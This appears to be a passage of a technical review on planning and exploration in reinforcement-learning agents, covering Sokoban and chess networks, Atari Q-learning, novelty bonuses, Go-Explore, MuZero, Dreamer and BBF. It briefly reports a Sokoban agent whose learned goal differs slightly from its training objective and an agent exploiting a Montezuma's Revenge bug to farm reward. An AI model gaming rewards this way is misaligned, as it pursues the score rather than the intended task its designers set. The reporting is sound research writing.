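All this is consistent with planning, but an agent could behave this way for other reasons. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* counts an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The experimenters trained probes to predict, from the activations at each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. When these predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes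 change as the network computes. In one level, a short, blocked route appears first and is then replaced by a longer one. When the agent stands still for five steps, the routes become steadily better predictions of its later actions.

The experimenters could also edit the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long route and normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never step here" at squares on the short route, and an arrow at the start of the long one. This made the agent solve the level by the long route in up to 98.8% of cases. The same kind of edit to a box's route worked in up to 80.6% of cases. Edits of similar size in random directions worked much less often.

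### The planning algorithm in the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a DRC network plans. The network stores its plan in 59 of its 96 channels, each of which is a grid of numbers the size of the board. A high number at some square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Erasing the values these 59 channels carry over from earlier steps cuts the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

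Take a box that has to go two squares down and two squares right to reach its target. The network plans the route in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. Start. The network marks possible pushes at the box ("down" and "right") and on the squares next to the target.
2. Extend. A fixed set of weights copies each mark to the next square in its direction. The routes grow forward from the box and backward from the target until they meet. Weaker weights let a route turn a corner, so the network prefers to go straight.
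3. Prune. A wall produces negative numbers. The same weights pass these back along the route, which erases its last few steps and lets another route take over.
4. Choose. If going down first and going right first both work, the two marks on the box's square suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

Part of this is a model of the game. The weights in the second stage encode where a box ends up after a push, and the negative weights rule out illegal pushes. The network learned this from training that only rewarded solved levels and boxes on targets. Taufeeque and colleagues checked their understanding by multiplying the extension weights by 1.4, which should help the network hold longer routes together. The network, trained on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 level.

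Taufeeque and colleagues also describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety for a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Its goal differs slightly from the one it was trained on. Training penalizes each step slightly, but the plan channels don't record how long a route is. The network usually chooses short routes only because they connect first, and the researchers could use this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

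### Networks trained to predict future positions

Leela and DRC learned to represent the future because it helped them choose moves. Researchers have also trained networks to predict it directly. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small chess transformer, DiffuSearch, to predict Stockfish's best move together with the resulting position, the best reply, and so on for four moves. During play, this whole sequence starts out blank. The network fills it in, erases the lowest-confidence entries and fills them in again, for 20 rounds, so its choice of move can change after it has predicted what follows. This takes more than one pass through the network, but it uses no search tree and no game rules.

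Ye and colleagues compared it with small transformers of the same design.

| Player | Elo, 10,000 training games | Elo, 100,000 training games |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the best move | 1,075 | 1,467 |
| The same with tree search, 100 simulations | 1,186 | 1,469 |
| Predicts action values | 1,294 | 1,521 |
| DiffuSearch | 1,728 | 1,995 |

DiffuSearch is far ahead of the others, but the tree search it is compared with is unusually weak. That search adds only two points in the last column, whereas 400 simulations add 566 to T82. Ye and colleagues suspect that errors in the small value network are the cause. The result doesn't establish that predicting the future inside a network can replace a good search.

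A second experiment tested which part of the prediction helps, by measuring how often the network agrees with Stockfish's best move.

| What the network predicts besides its move | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.1% |
| Future moves only | 15.1% |
| Random moves and unrelated positions | 22.7% |
| Random moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

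Almost all of DiffuSearch's improvement comes from learning how moves change the board, even if the moves are random. A network trained on random continuations can't be choosing its move by checking that a good continuation follows. It seems more likely that the network learns how chess works by predicting positions, and that this knowledge directly improves its first move. Extra rounds of refinement during play brought only modest gains. DiffuSearch therefore contains a model of the game, but there is little evidence that it uses that model to search.

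Language models can search explicitly by writing out a search tree as text. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to track the board and estimate the value of each legal move. They then trained it on written search trees, up to three levels deep with two to five moves at each branch, so that it would write a tree before choosing a move. In one position, the model at first rates a move to d6 highest, but after writing out a tree it finds the only winning move, a capture on g6. Its play improves as the trees get larger.

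The model searches during play without a separate search program. It writes down future positions one token at a time and reads them again before choosing a move, so it belongs with MuZero rather than with networks that answer in a single pass.

### Search, a model of the game, or stored patterns?

Stored patterns can look like foresight, as with the Leela Zero network's shortcut for ladders. T82 might have a similar pattern for sacrifices, such as "a rook can use the file that this capture opens". Such a pattern would make h4 important and let a probe find the rook's move. If it applied anywhere on the board and at any point in a line, it would also explain why the same heads respond to the third, fifth and seventh moves. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction also depends partly on definitions, because a reusable pattern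 for what a move makes possible is already a simple form of prediction.

Unfamiliar conditions provide a better test, since a network that plans should adapt where one that relies on learned patterns would fail. The Sokoban network forms sensible plans even when levels have extra boxes, walls that appear or disappear during play, or no agent on the board. Cruz proposes a similar test for Leela, using chess with slightly different rules.

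The case that the network has learned a model of the game is also stronger in Sokoban, where the weights encode the effect of a push. T82 has heads that follow the moves of each piece, but training did not have to produce all of this, because the network's input lists the squares that a piece could reach from each square. No one has extracted from T82 a representation of the whole board as it would stand after the knight sacrifice and the capture.

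A search has to generate alternatives, evaluate them and use the results to choose, and it should improve with more time. The Sokoban network does all of this, though it grows routes from both ends at once, which has little in common with MCTS. T82 represents future moves and uses them, sometimes along two lines at once, but its depth is fixed at 15 layers, so it can't spend more computation on a hard position. The evidence supports calling this look-ahead, but not search.

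Guez and colleagues judge planning by behaviour alone. They ask whether a network that reproduced a planner's choices almost perfectly should be disqualified from counting as planning by its internal workings. The mechanism may not matter much for predicting what an agent will do in familiar situations. It matters more in unfamiliar ones, where a network with a usable model can work out something new, while a network with only stored patterns depends on one of them fitting.

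## Model-free agents on Atari and the hard-exploration games

The Sokoban agent learned to plan through model-free training, which researchers have tested most widely on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. An Atari agent sees the screen, chooses among up to 18 joystick actions and receives the change in score as its reward. Agents that never predict a frame outscore people on most of the 57 games in the standard set. But in a few games, an agent must take a long series of correct actions before it earns any points, and for years agents of this kind scored nothing in those games.

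### One update of Q-learning

Most of these agents learn an action value, Q(s,a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and playing as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent normally plays the action with the highest Q.

Q-learning improves these estimates from single steps of play. Suppose the agent took action *a* in state *s*, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The target for Q(s,a) is then

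r + γ · max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The target adds the reward the agent just received to its current estimate of the best it can do from there.

In this example, a corridor has three rooms, A, B and C, with a treasure worth 1 point just past C, where the game ends. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and every update moves a value halfway to its target. The agent walks through the corridor from left to right several times and updates after each step.

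| Walks completed | Q(A, right) | Q(B, right) | Q(C, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| very many | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

On the third walk, the agent steps from A to B and receives no reward. In B, moving right has a value of 0.225 and moving left a value of 0, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025. The update moves the old value of 0 halfway to this target, to about 0.10.

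The treasure's value spreads back one room per walk. The final value in A depends on how far away the treasure is, but it doesn't describe what room B looks like. The s′ in the formula is the room the agent actually reached, so the agent doesn't have to predict it.

### From a table to a network

A table of values works for three rooms but not for every possible Atari screen. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a convolutional network, the deep Q-network or DQN. Its training repeats five steps:

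1. Act. The network takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs a value for every action in one pass. The agent plays the action with the highest value, or a random one with probability ε. Over the first million frames, ε falls from 1 to 0.1.
2. Store. The agent saves the state, action, reward and next state in a memory that holds the latest million steps.
3. Sample. It draws 32 saved steps at random.
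4. Compute targets. It applies the formula above to each of them.
5. Train. It adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between each Q(s,a) and its target.

Saving and reusing old steps is called experience replay. It lets the agent learn from the same step many times, and it mixes steps from different times so that the agent doesn't train only on consecutive frames, which are nearly identical. It also weakens a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe. If moving left is currently the best action, new experience comes mostly from the left side of the screen, and training on that alone could leave the agent stuck with a poor strategy.

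Another problem is that the network computes its own targets, so each change to its weights also changes the targets. Later versions of DQN therefore compute the targets with a target network, a frozen copy that the program updates only occasionally.

DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games it was first tried on, and beat an expert human on three. It is model-free, like QZero, a Go program that learns from stored moves in much the same way.

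### From Rainbow to Agent57

Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six improvements to DQN, then removed them one at a time to see which mattered. Multi-step targets and prioritized replay mattered most. Multi-step targets add up several actual rewards, three in Rainbow's case, before using an estimate for the rest. In the corridor, a three-step target for A would be 0.81 on the first walk. Prioritized replay draws the steps with the largest prediction errors more often. In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), DQN with prioritized replay beat ordinary DQN on 41 of 49 games.

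Double Q-learning, another of the six, reduces the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. If three actions are each worth 1.0 and the network estimates 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3, standard Q-learning uses 1.3 in its target. Double Q-learning chooses the action with one network and takes its value from the other, so the same error is less likely to affect both the choice and the value.

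In 2018, R2D2 added many parallel copies of the game and a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. According to *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), the agent of that name was the first to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. The counts for DQN and Rainbow below come from *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021), which used 53 of those games.

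| Agent | Median | Mean | Mean, capped at 100% per game | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | – | – | 24 of 53 |
| Rainbow | 223% | – | – | 40 of 53 |
| R2D2 | 1,936% | 4,622% | 94.3% | 52 of 57 |
| Agent57 | 1,933% | 4,766% | 100% | 57 of 57 |
| MuZero (searches with a learned model) | 2,382% | 5,662% | 89.9% | 51 of 57 |

Since then, much of the research has aimed to get similar scores from less play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) is typical. It reports that its agent, MEME, scored 217,587 in Asteroids after 200 million frames, twice what Agent57 scored after 90 billion, but only a sixth of Agent57's score in Alien. The term "model-free" has also become less clear-cut. MR.Q, a baseline in *NASDAQ* (2026), trains its internal features by self-prediction but still learns its values in the model-free way.

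### What a human-normalized score hides

The percentages in the table are human-normalized scores:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On the human-normalized scale, a random player gets 0% and the reference human gets 100%. In Montezuma's Revenge, a random player scores 0 points, the human 4,753 and Agent57 9,352, so Agent57's normalized score is 197%.

A few games dominate the mean. In James Bond, the human scores 303 points and Agent57 scores 135,785, a human-normalized score of about 49,600%. That game contributes 870 of the 4,766 percentage points in Agent57's mean.

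The median does not depend on how badly an agent does in its worst games. Agent57's median of 1,933% is its result in Yars' Revenge, its 29th best of the 57 games, and would be the same if it had scored nothing in the 28 games below. R2D2 has a slightly higher median even though it scores below the human in five games. Badia and colleagues therefore also report a mean with each game capped at 100%, which shows how close an agent comes to human level across all the games. MuZero has the best median and mean in the table but the worst capped mean, because it failed completely at several games.

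The human baseline is also low. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a person who has played for two hours, and notes that agents with mean scores above 10,000% remain far behind human records. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) proposes using the world record as the baseline instead. The record for Montezuma's Revenge is 1.2 million points, which would reduce Agent57's score on that game from 197% to less than 1%.

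Test conditions also affect the results. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) object that Badia and colleagues tested Agent57 in almost deterministic games, where the same actions usually lead to the same result. The community's recommended test uses "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, so a memorised sequence doesn't work. Many papers also report results for the best version of an agent from any point in training. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses sticky actions and averages the last three evaluations. Its two main agents scored 2,805 and 4,315 in Alien, where the reference human scored 7,128 and Agent57 scored 297,638.

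Even a score measured fairly may not reflect what a person would call playing the game. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a bug in Montezuma's Revenge that lets an agent carrying a key touch a skull's platform, lose the key and collect a reward. The key reappears in the first room, so the agent can repeat this forever and never explore further. For similar reasons, *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) reports both the human-normalized score and a second score based on the goals in each game's manual.

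### Why random exploration fails

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the only rewards are 100 points for taking a key and 300 for opening a door (*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). To reach the key, the player has to climb ladders, jump to a rope and get past a rolling skull, and a single mistake means losing a life.

As a rough estimate, if reaching the key takes 100 decisions and half of the actions are good enough at each one, a random player's chance of success per attempt is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A standard training run of 200 million frames, with one decision every four frames, allows 500,000 attempts of this length. In that many attempts, a random player could expect one success only if the sequence were no longer than about 19 decisions. If only one of the 18 actions worked at each decision, the limit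 would be between four and five decisions.

The real odds vary by room, but the exponential decline matters more. Until the agent finds a reward, every Q-learning target is 0 + γ × 0, so there is no value to spread to earlier states.

Some games are hard to explore for reasons other than long distances. In Freeway, a chicken scores by crossing a road, and holding the joystick forward usually gets it across eventually. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) notes that a random policy will almost surely never score within 100,000 frames, because it wanders back and forth. In Pitfall, a random player loses 229 points on average, so an agent can improve by avoiding everything. This may be why several capable agents ended with exactly 0.

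Skiing poses a different problem. The only reward comes at the end and depends on the total time, including a five-second penalty for each missed gate. The agent always receives this reward, but has to work out which of its many actions lowered it.

### Rewards for novelty

One remedy is to pay the agent for reaching unfamiliar states by adding a bonus to the game's own reward. The simplest bonus depends on n(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

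bonus = 1 / √n(s)

The exploration bonus is 1 on the first visit to a screen, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so researchers replaced the visit count with a *pseudo-count*. It comes from a model of how common each kind of screen has been so far, and similar screens share their counts. The model summarises past experience and does not predict what an action will do. The best methods of this type found about half the rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

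An agent can also earn an exploration bonus for wrongly predicting the next frame, because its errors are usually larger in unfamiliar places. But some things stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them. An agent in front of a television showing random static would keep collecting the bonus and never leave, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) change what the agent predicts so that random events don't inflate its exploration bonus. They take a network with random weights and never train it. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output on every frame the agent sees, and the remaining error, which is small on familiar frames and large on new ones, is the bonus. The correct output depends only on the current frame, so randomness in what happens next doesn't make it unpredictable.

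Burda and colleagues first trained agents on this bonus alone, without the game score. The agents consistently found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. In four of five runs with the best setting, the agents' highest-scoring game reached 6,700 points, compared with the human average of 4,753. Agents have to use keys and doors to reach new rooms, so they pick up points while looking for novelty. When the score was included in training, the best agent often found 22 of the level's 24 rooms.

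*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards the agent for learning progress, meaning improvement in its predictions, rather than for prediction error. Predictions of TV static never improve, so the bonus disappears. According to the paper, this agent got meaningful scores in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

### Never Give Up and Agent57

Novelty bonuses fade as the agent gets used to a place. If it passed a room many times without finding the exit, it has little reason to return. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, add a memory that starts empty in every game. The bonus depends on how many similar states the agent has already visited *in this game*:

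bonus = 1 / √(number of similar states in memory)

The number is a sum of similarities to the nearest stored states, so closer matches add more. A room the agent has seen a thousand times in earlier games still earns a bonus on the first visit in a new game. Random network distillation then multiplies the bonus by up to five if the state is also unfamiliar over the agent's lifetime.

The method needs a measure of how similar two states are. Badia and colleagues built a maze whose walls change colour at random at every step, so the agent almost never sees the same picture twice and checking for new pictures is useless. They train a network to infer from two consecutive frames which action the agent took between them, whereas a world model predicts the result of an action. Wall colours don't help with this task, so the network learns to ignore them and to represent what the agent can control.

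Never Give Up was the first agent to score in Pitfall without demonstrations or hand-made features, averaging 8,400 points. It learns a family of policies that give different weights to novelty, including one trained only on the game's score. But it gives each policy the same amount of practice, and it did worse than R2D2 on some easier games.

Agent57 adds a controller that chooses among 32 combinations of novelty weight and discount factor (γ), favouring those that have recently scored best. The discount factor matters for games like Skiing. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 decisions away counts for 0.004% of its value; with γ at 0.9999, it counts for 90%. Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames. The last game it passed was Skiing, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at normal speed.

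### Going back to saved states

Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier agents to two other problems. In *detachment*, an agent leaves a promising area half explored and later forgets how to get back. In *derailment*, the random actions that help an agent explore also prevent it from returning to a promising area. If each of the 100 decisions on a route has a 10% chance of being random, the agent completes the route without a random action about once in 38,000 tries.

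Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has reached. Similar screens, after heavy shrinking, count as one place, or *cell*. The program repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it by loading the saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions. Each repeats the previous action with probability 95%, so the agent moves in a consistent direction.
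4. Save every new cell, along with the route to it. Replace an old route if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

The result is a list of fixed action sequences, and one sticky action could ruin any of them. A second phase therefore adds random disturbances to the game and trains a network to imitate the best sequences. The trained network plays without saved states.

Unlike an ordinary player, Go-Explore can load a saved state, so it can try one continuation, go back, and try another from exactly the same position, as a tree search does. The emulator then serves as a perfect model of the game, although the agent never learns one. Hosu and Rebedea (2016) had used a similar idea in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, where they started training from saved points in human games. In the published version of the Go-Explore paper, Ecoffet, Huizinga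 and colleagues (2021) compare the archive to the frontier of a classical planning algorithm, the set of positions still to be expanded.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that never loads a saved state during exploration. It trains a network to travel to a chosen cell by following the best route found so far, and then explores from there.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
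| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| Agent57 (mostly deterministic games) | 9,352 | 18,756 |
| Go-Explore, saved states, shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, saved states, hand-chosen features | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, no saved states, hand-chosen features | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The hand-chosen features are the agent's room and position, plus its level and keys in Montezuma's Revenge. These features raise the scores in the last two rows enormously, and Agent57 didn't have them.

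Two papers from 2026 continue in this direction. *TopoExplore* uses Go-Explore's cells for the same two games. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* explores with a tree search guided by uncertainty, replacing failed runs with copies of the current best one.

### Foresight, memory or novelty

Exploration in these games doesn't require foresight. The agents trained by random network distillation, Never Give Up and Agent57 all scored in Montezuma's Revenge without forecasting the results of their actions. Some of them have recurrent networks and might have learned to plan internally, as the Sokoban agent did. The scores alone can't rule this out, but the exploration methods don't depend on it.

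Searching ahead isn't enough to solve hard-exploration games either. MuZero searches before every move, yet Badia and colleagues list its score as 0 in both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. Search selects moves that are predicted to lead to reward, and if the agent has never found any reward, its model and value estimates can't guide the search toward it.

A reward for novelty encourages an agent to explore, but memory seems to make a larger difference. Ecoffet and colleagues cite a count-based agent that used the same hand-chosen features as Go-Explore and scored 12,240 in Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore without saved states scored eight times as much, although it also had to reach each place by playing. The two agents differ in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Similarly, in a simulated robot task, Go-Explore with saved states learned to find an object and put it on a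 shelf, while a count-based agent with the same features never received a reward, even after 50 times as much training.

Go-Explore also benefits from loading saved states. With the same features, it scored about 18 times as much in Montezuma's Revenge when it could load saved states as when it couldn't, and five times as much in Pitfall. The version without saved states was still improving when training stopped, so these ratios may overstate the lasting difference.

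If rewards come often enough, a model-free agent may need none of these aids. Craftax is a survival game that rewards many intermediate achievements, such as crafting tools and reaching deeper dungeon levels. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a recurrent network on the game from scratch with PPO, a standard model-free method. After 20 billion steps, the network reached 71% of the maximum possible reward.

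Prior knowledge offers another way around the problem. A person who sees a key and a locked door can guess that the key opens the door, and so can a language model. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four agents based on that model finished the game in about 27 hours. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won the dungeon game NetHack on its third attempt. Neither system had to find the goal by chance, but the Minecraft agents also made explicit plans, so their success doesn't show how much knowledge helped and how much planning did.

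## How much experience agents need with and without a learned model

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human benchmark in the last of its Atari games, while the person who set the benchmark had practised each game for about two hours. A learned model could reduce how much experience an agent needs, because an agent that can predict the results of its actions doesn't have to try all of them in the game.

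Agents use learned models in two ways. MuZero searches its model before each decision, much as AlphaZero searches with the rules of chess. The Dreamer agents use their models in training to generate imagined play, from which a policy learns to act without planning. Comparing these agents with model-free ones can help show whether a model lets an agent play better or only reach the same level with less experience.

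### MuZero: searching a learned model

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build MuZero from three connected networks:

- The representation network turns recent observations (in Atari, the last 32 frames and actions) into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
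- The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value.

MuZero chooses actions with the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero, but its tree consists of hidden states instead of board positions. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 per decision in Atari. Suppose a simulation in Ms. Pac-Man follows two actions with predicted rewards of 10 and 0, and ends in a hidden state with a value of 200. With a discount factor of 0.997, this simulation values the first action at 10 + 0 + 0.997² × 200 = 208.8 points. After the last simulation, MuZero picks an action at random, favoring those the search visited most.

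Training starts from a stored stretch of play. The representation network sees the real frames up to some moment, and the dynamics network then applies the next five actions that the agent took, without seeing any more frames. The loss adds up the errors at every step *k*, from 0 to 5:

l = Σ [ l_r(u, r) + l_v(z, v) + l_p(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here r, v and p are the predicted reward, value and policy at step *k*. The targets are the reward u the agent received, an estimate z of its later rewards, and the visit shares π from the search it ran at that point. The last term discourages large weights, as in AlphaZero.

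MuZero's training loss doesn't require the hidden state to resemble the screen, so the model can leave out a moving background that never affects the score. MuZero still matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without using the rules inside its search. Search helped less in Atari, where scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per decision and then levelled off. The policy network already played well there with a single simulation.

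### Dreamer: learning from imagined play

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which also has three parts: a world model, a policy network called the actor, and a value network called the critic.

Dreamer's world model compresses each frame into a short code and keeps a running memory of earlier codes and actions, which it uses to predict the next code. It also predicts the reward and whether the game continues. The model reconstructs each frame from its code, so its internal state has to describe what is on the screen, unlike MuZero's.

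The actor and critic learn entirely in sequences that the world model generates:

1. Start from a state that the agent reached in real play.
2. Let the actor choose an action and the world model predict the reward and the next state. Repeat this for 15 steps.
3. Work backward from the end to calculate a return R for each step.
4. Train the critic to predict R. Make an action more likely if its R was higher than the critic expected, and less likely if it was lower.

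The return combines predicted rewards with the critic's estimates:

R = r + γ · ((1 − λ) · v′ + λ · R′)

Here r is the predicted reward, and v′ and R′ are the critic's value and the return one step later. Dreamer sets γ to 0.997 and λ to 0.95. The last step has no R′, so Dreamer uses v′ instead.

Suppose the last imagined action earns 1 point and leads to a state that the critic values at 10. Its return is 1 + 0.997 × 10 = 10.97. The action before it earned nothing and led to a state valued at 8, so its return is 0.997 × (0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 10.97) = 10.79. If the critic's estimate before that action was 9, the return is 1.79 higher, and training makes the action more likely even though the agent may never have tried it in the real game.

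In real play, the world model updates its memory and the actor chooses an action from the result. It doesn't try out alternatives first.

### The two-hour test

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test now called Atari 100k. An agent may make 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, which don't include Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall. Each decision lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames per game, or 111 minutes at normal speed.

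The SimPLe agent learned to predict each game's video and trained its policy in the predicted video. It outscored the best model-free agents in most games, in some by more than a factor of ten. This looked like good evidence that a learned model reduces the experience an agent needs.

### Stored play as a kind of model

Model-free agents such as DQN also reuse their experience, through replay. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argue that the store of past steps is itself a limited model. It returns exactly the reward and next state that followed, but only for a state and action the agent has already tried.

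After one walk through the corridor with three rooms and a treasure, the agent has stored three steps. If it trains on them repeatedly, the values settle at 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00, the same as after very many real walks. A perfect learned model that started from the same rooms and actions would produce exactly the same updates, and an imperfect one would add errors. But the stored steps don't show what would have happened if the agent had turned left in room B.

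Van Hasselt and colleagues call any extra computation that improves behaviour without new data "planning", so by their definition replay is planning too. They predicted that replay should do at least as well as a learned model that only generates steps from states the agent has already visited. To test this, they changed three settings of Rainbow:

- It trained after every decision instead of every fourth.
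- Its targets added up 20 real rewards instead of 3.
- It started learning after 1,600 decisions instead of 20,000.

This "data-efficient Rainbow" matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 decisions. By 100,000 its median was about 25% higher, and it was ahead in 17 of the 26 games. It trained on 3.2 million stored steps, compared with SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined ones. So SimPLe's advantage over earlier model-free agents seems to have come largely from how little those agents trained on their data.

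Imagined steps can also make learning unstable. For example, in a game with two states and no rewards, both states have a true value of zero. Suppose a network with a single weight w values state 1 at w and state 2 at 2w. From either state, the next state is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so its average value is 1.5w, and a discount factor of 0.99 makes the target 1.485w. This target is above w, so an update in state 1 moves the weight away from zero, but it is below 2w, so an update in state 2 moves the weight back toward zero. In real play both states are equally common, and the weight shrinks toward zero overall. If more than about 68% of the updates start from state 1, the weight grows without limit. Such a mismatch between the states being updated and the states that follow can arise when the starting states come from stored play and the next states come from a learned model, because the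 model may lead to states that are rare in the stored play.

Van Hasselt and colleagues expected models to be more useful for planning ahead from the current state. If the model wrongly predicts a shortcut, the agent tries it and gets the data needed to correct the model. In a small four-room maze, agents that searched deeper in a learned model needed fewer steps to complete their runs.

### EfficientZero and BBF

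EfficientZero uses its model in just this way. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, found that MuZero does poorly with only two hours of play, and made three changes:

- *More to learn from.* A reward is a single number and is often zero, which gives the dynamics network little to learn from. EfficientZero also trains the predicted hidden state to match the hidden state computed from the next real frame, which has hundreds of numbers or more.
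- *Totals instead of exact timing.* When a Pong player stands still, it is easy to predict that the ball will get past, but hard to predict in which frame. EfficientZero therefore predicts the sum of rewards over several steps.
- *Fresh estimates for old play.* Rewards in old recordings come from a weaker policy, so training corrects the value targets with estimates from the current model.

EfficientZero was the first agent to exceed the human average on this test. Its scores were close to those DQN reached after 500 times as much play.

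Two years later a model-free agent did about as well. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced this agent, BBF, a descendant of Rainbow that learns action values from stored play and chooses actions without search. Its network has 15 layers, compared with DQN's three convolutional layers, and each layer is four times its usual width. BBF trains eight times per decision, while DQN trains once every four decisions.

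So much training on so little data would normally make a network overfit to its early experience. BBF therefore resets its last layers to random weights after every 40,000 updates, moves the earlier layers halfway toward random weights, and relearns from the stored play. After each reset, the number of real rewards added up in each target falls gradually from ten to three, because longer targets speed up learning but shorter ones are more accurate in the end. The discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997 over the same period.

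The scores below are human-normalized. Those for SimPLe and DreamerV3 come from Hafner and colleagues, those for data-efficient Rainbow and BBF from Schwarzer and colleagues, and EfficientZero's from its own paper. The two most recent agents come from *DyMoDreamer* and *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026). The latter trains one model instead of a separate one for each game.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Learns a model? | Plans during play? |
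|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | 33% | 13% | yes | no |
| Data-efficient Rainbow (2019) | 35% | 19% | no, only replay | no |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 194% | 109% | yes | yes |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 125% | 49% | yes | no |
| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% | only as an extra training task | no |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 157% | 71% | yes | no |
| Mixture-of-World Models (2026) | 110% | – | yes | no |

BBF has a higher mean score than EfficientZero but a lower median. Schwarzer and colleagues prefer the average of the middle half of all runs, on which BBF scores 1.045 and EfficientZero 1.020. This is effectively a tie, especially since EfficientZero's figure comes from three runs per game. The two agents are good at different games. EfficientZero scored 25,558 in Asterix compared with BBF's 3,946, while BBF scored 7,549 in Chopper Command compared with EfficientZero's 1,117.

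The newer agents that learn in imagined play still score below both. The best result probably belongs to EfficientZero V2, which searches a learned model before every action. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) calls it the state of the art on this test. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agent beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks in Atari and simulated robotics.

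### Is BBF really model-free?

BBF never uses a model to choose actions or generate experience, but an additional loss trains its network to predict its own internal description of later frames. Scores fell substantially when Schwarzer and colleagues removed this loss, which they call "extremely similar" to the one in EfficientZero. According to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), which builds on BBF, the loss helps the network form useful features earlier in training.

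DreamerV3 also depends heavily on learning features by reconstructing frames. Its scores dropped much further when its features came only from predicting rewards and values than when they came only from reconstructing frames. Part of the benefit of a learned model may therefore come from the features the network learns while training it, even if the model is never used for search or for training an agent inside it. DiffuSearch, the chess network that predicts future positions, gained most of its strength in a similar way.

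*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, ranks the prediction loss sixth in importance among BBF's components, behind network size, updates per decision, resets, the changing length of the targets, and a penalty on large weights.

### Network size, updates and tuning

The agents in the table differ in much more than whether they learn a model, so the table can't isolate what the model contributes.

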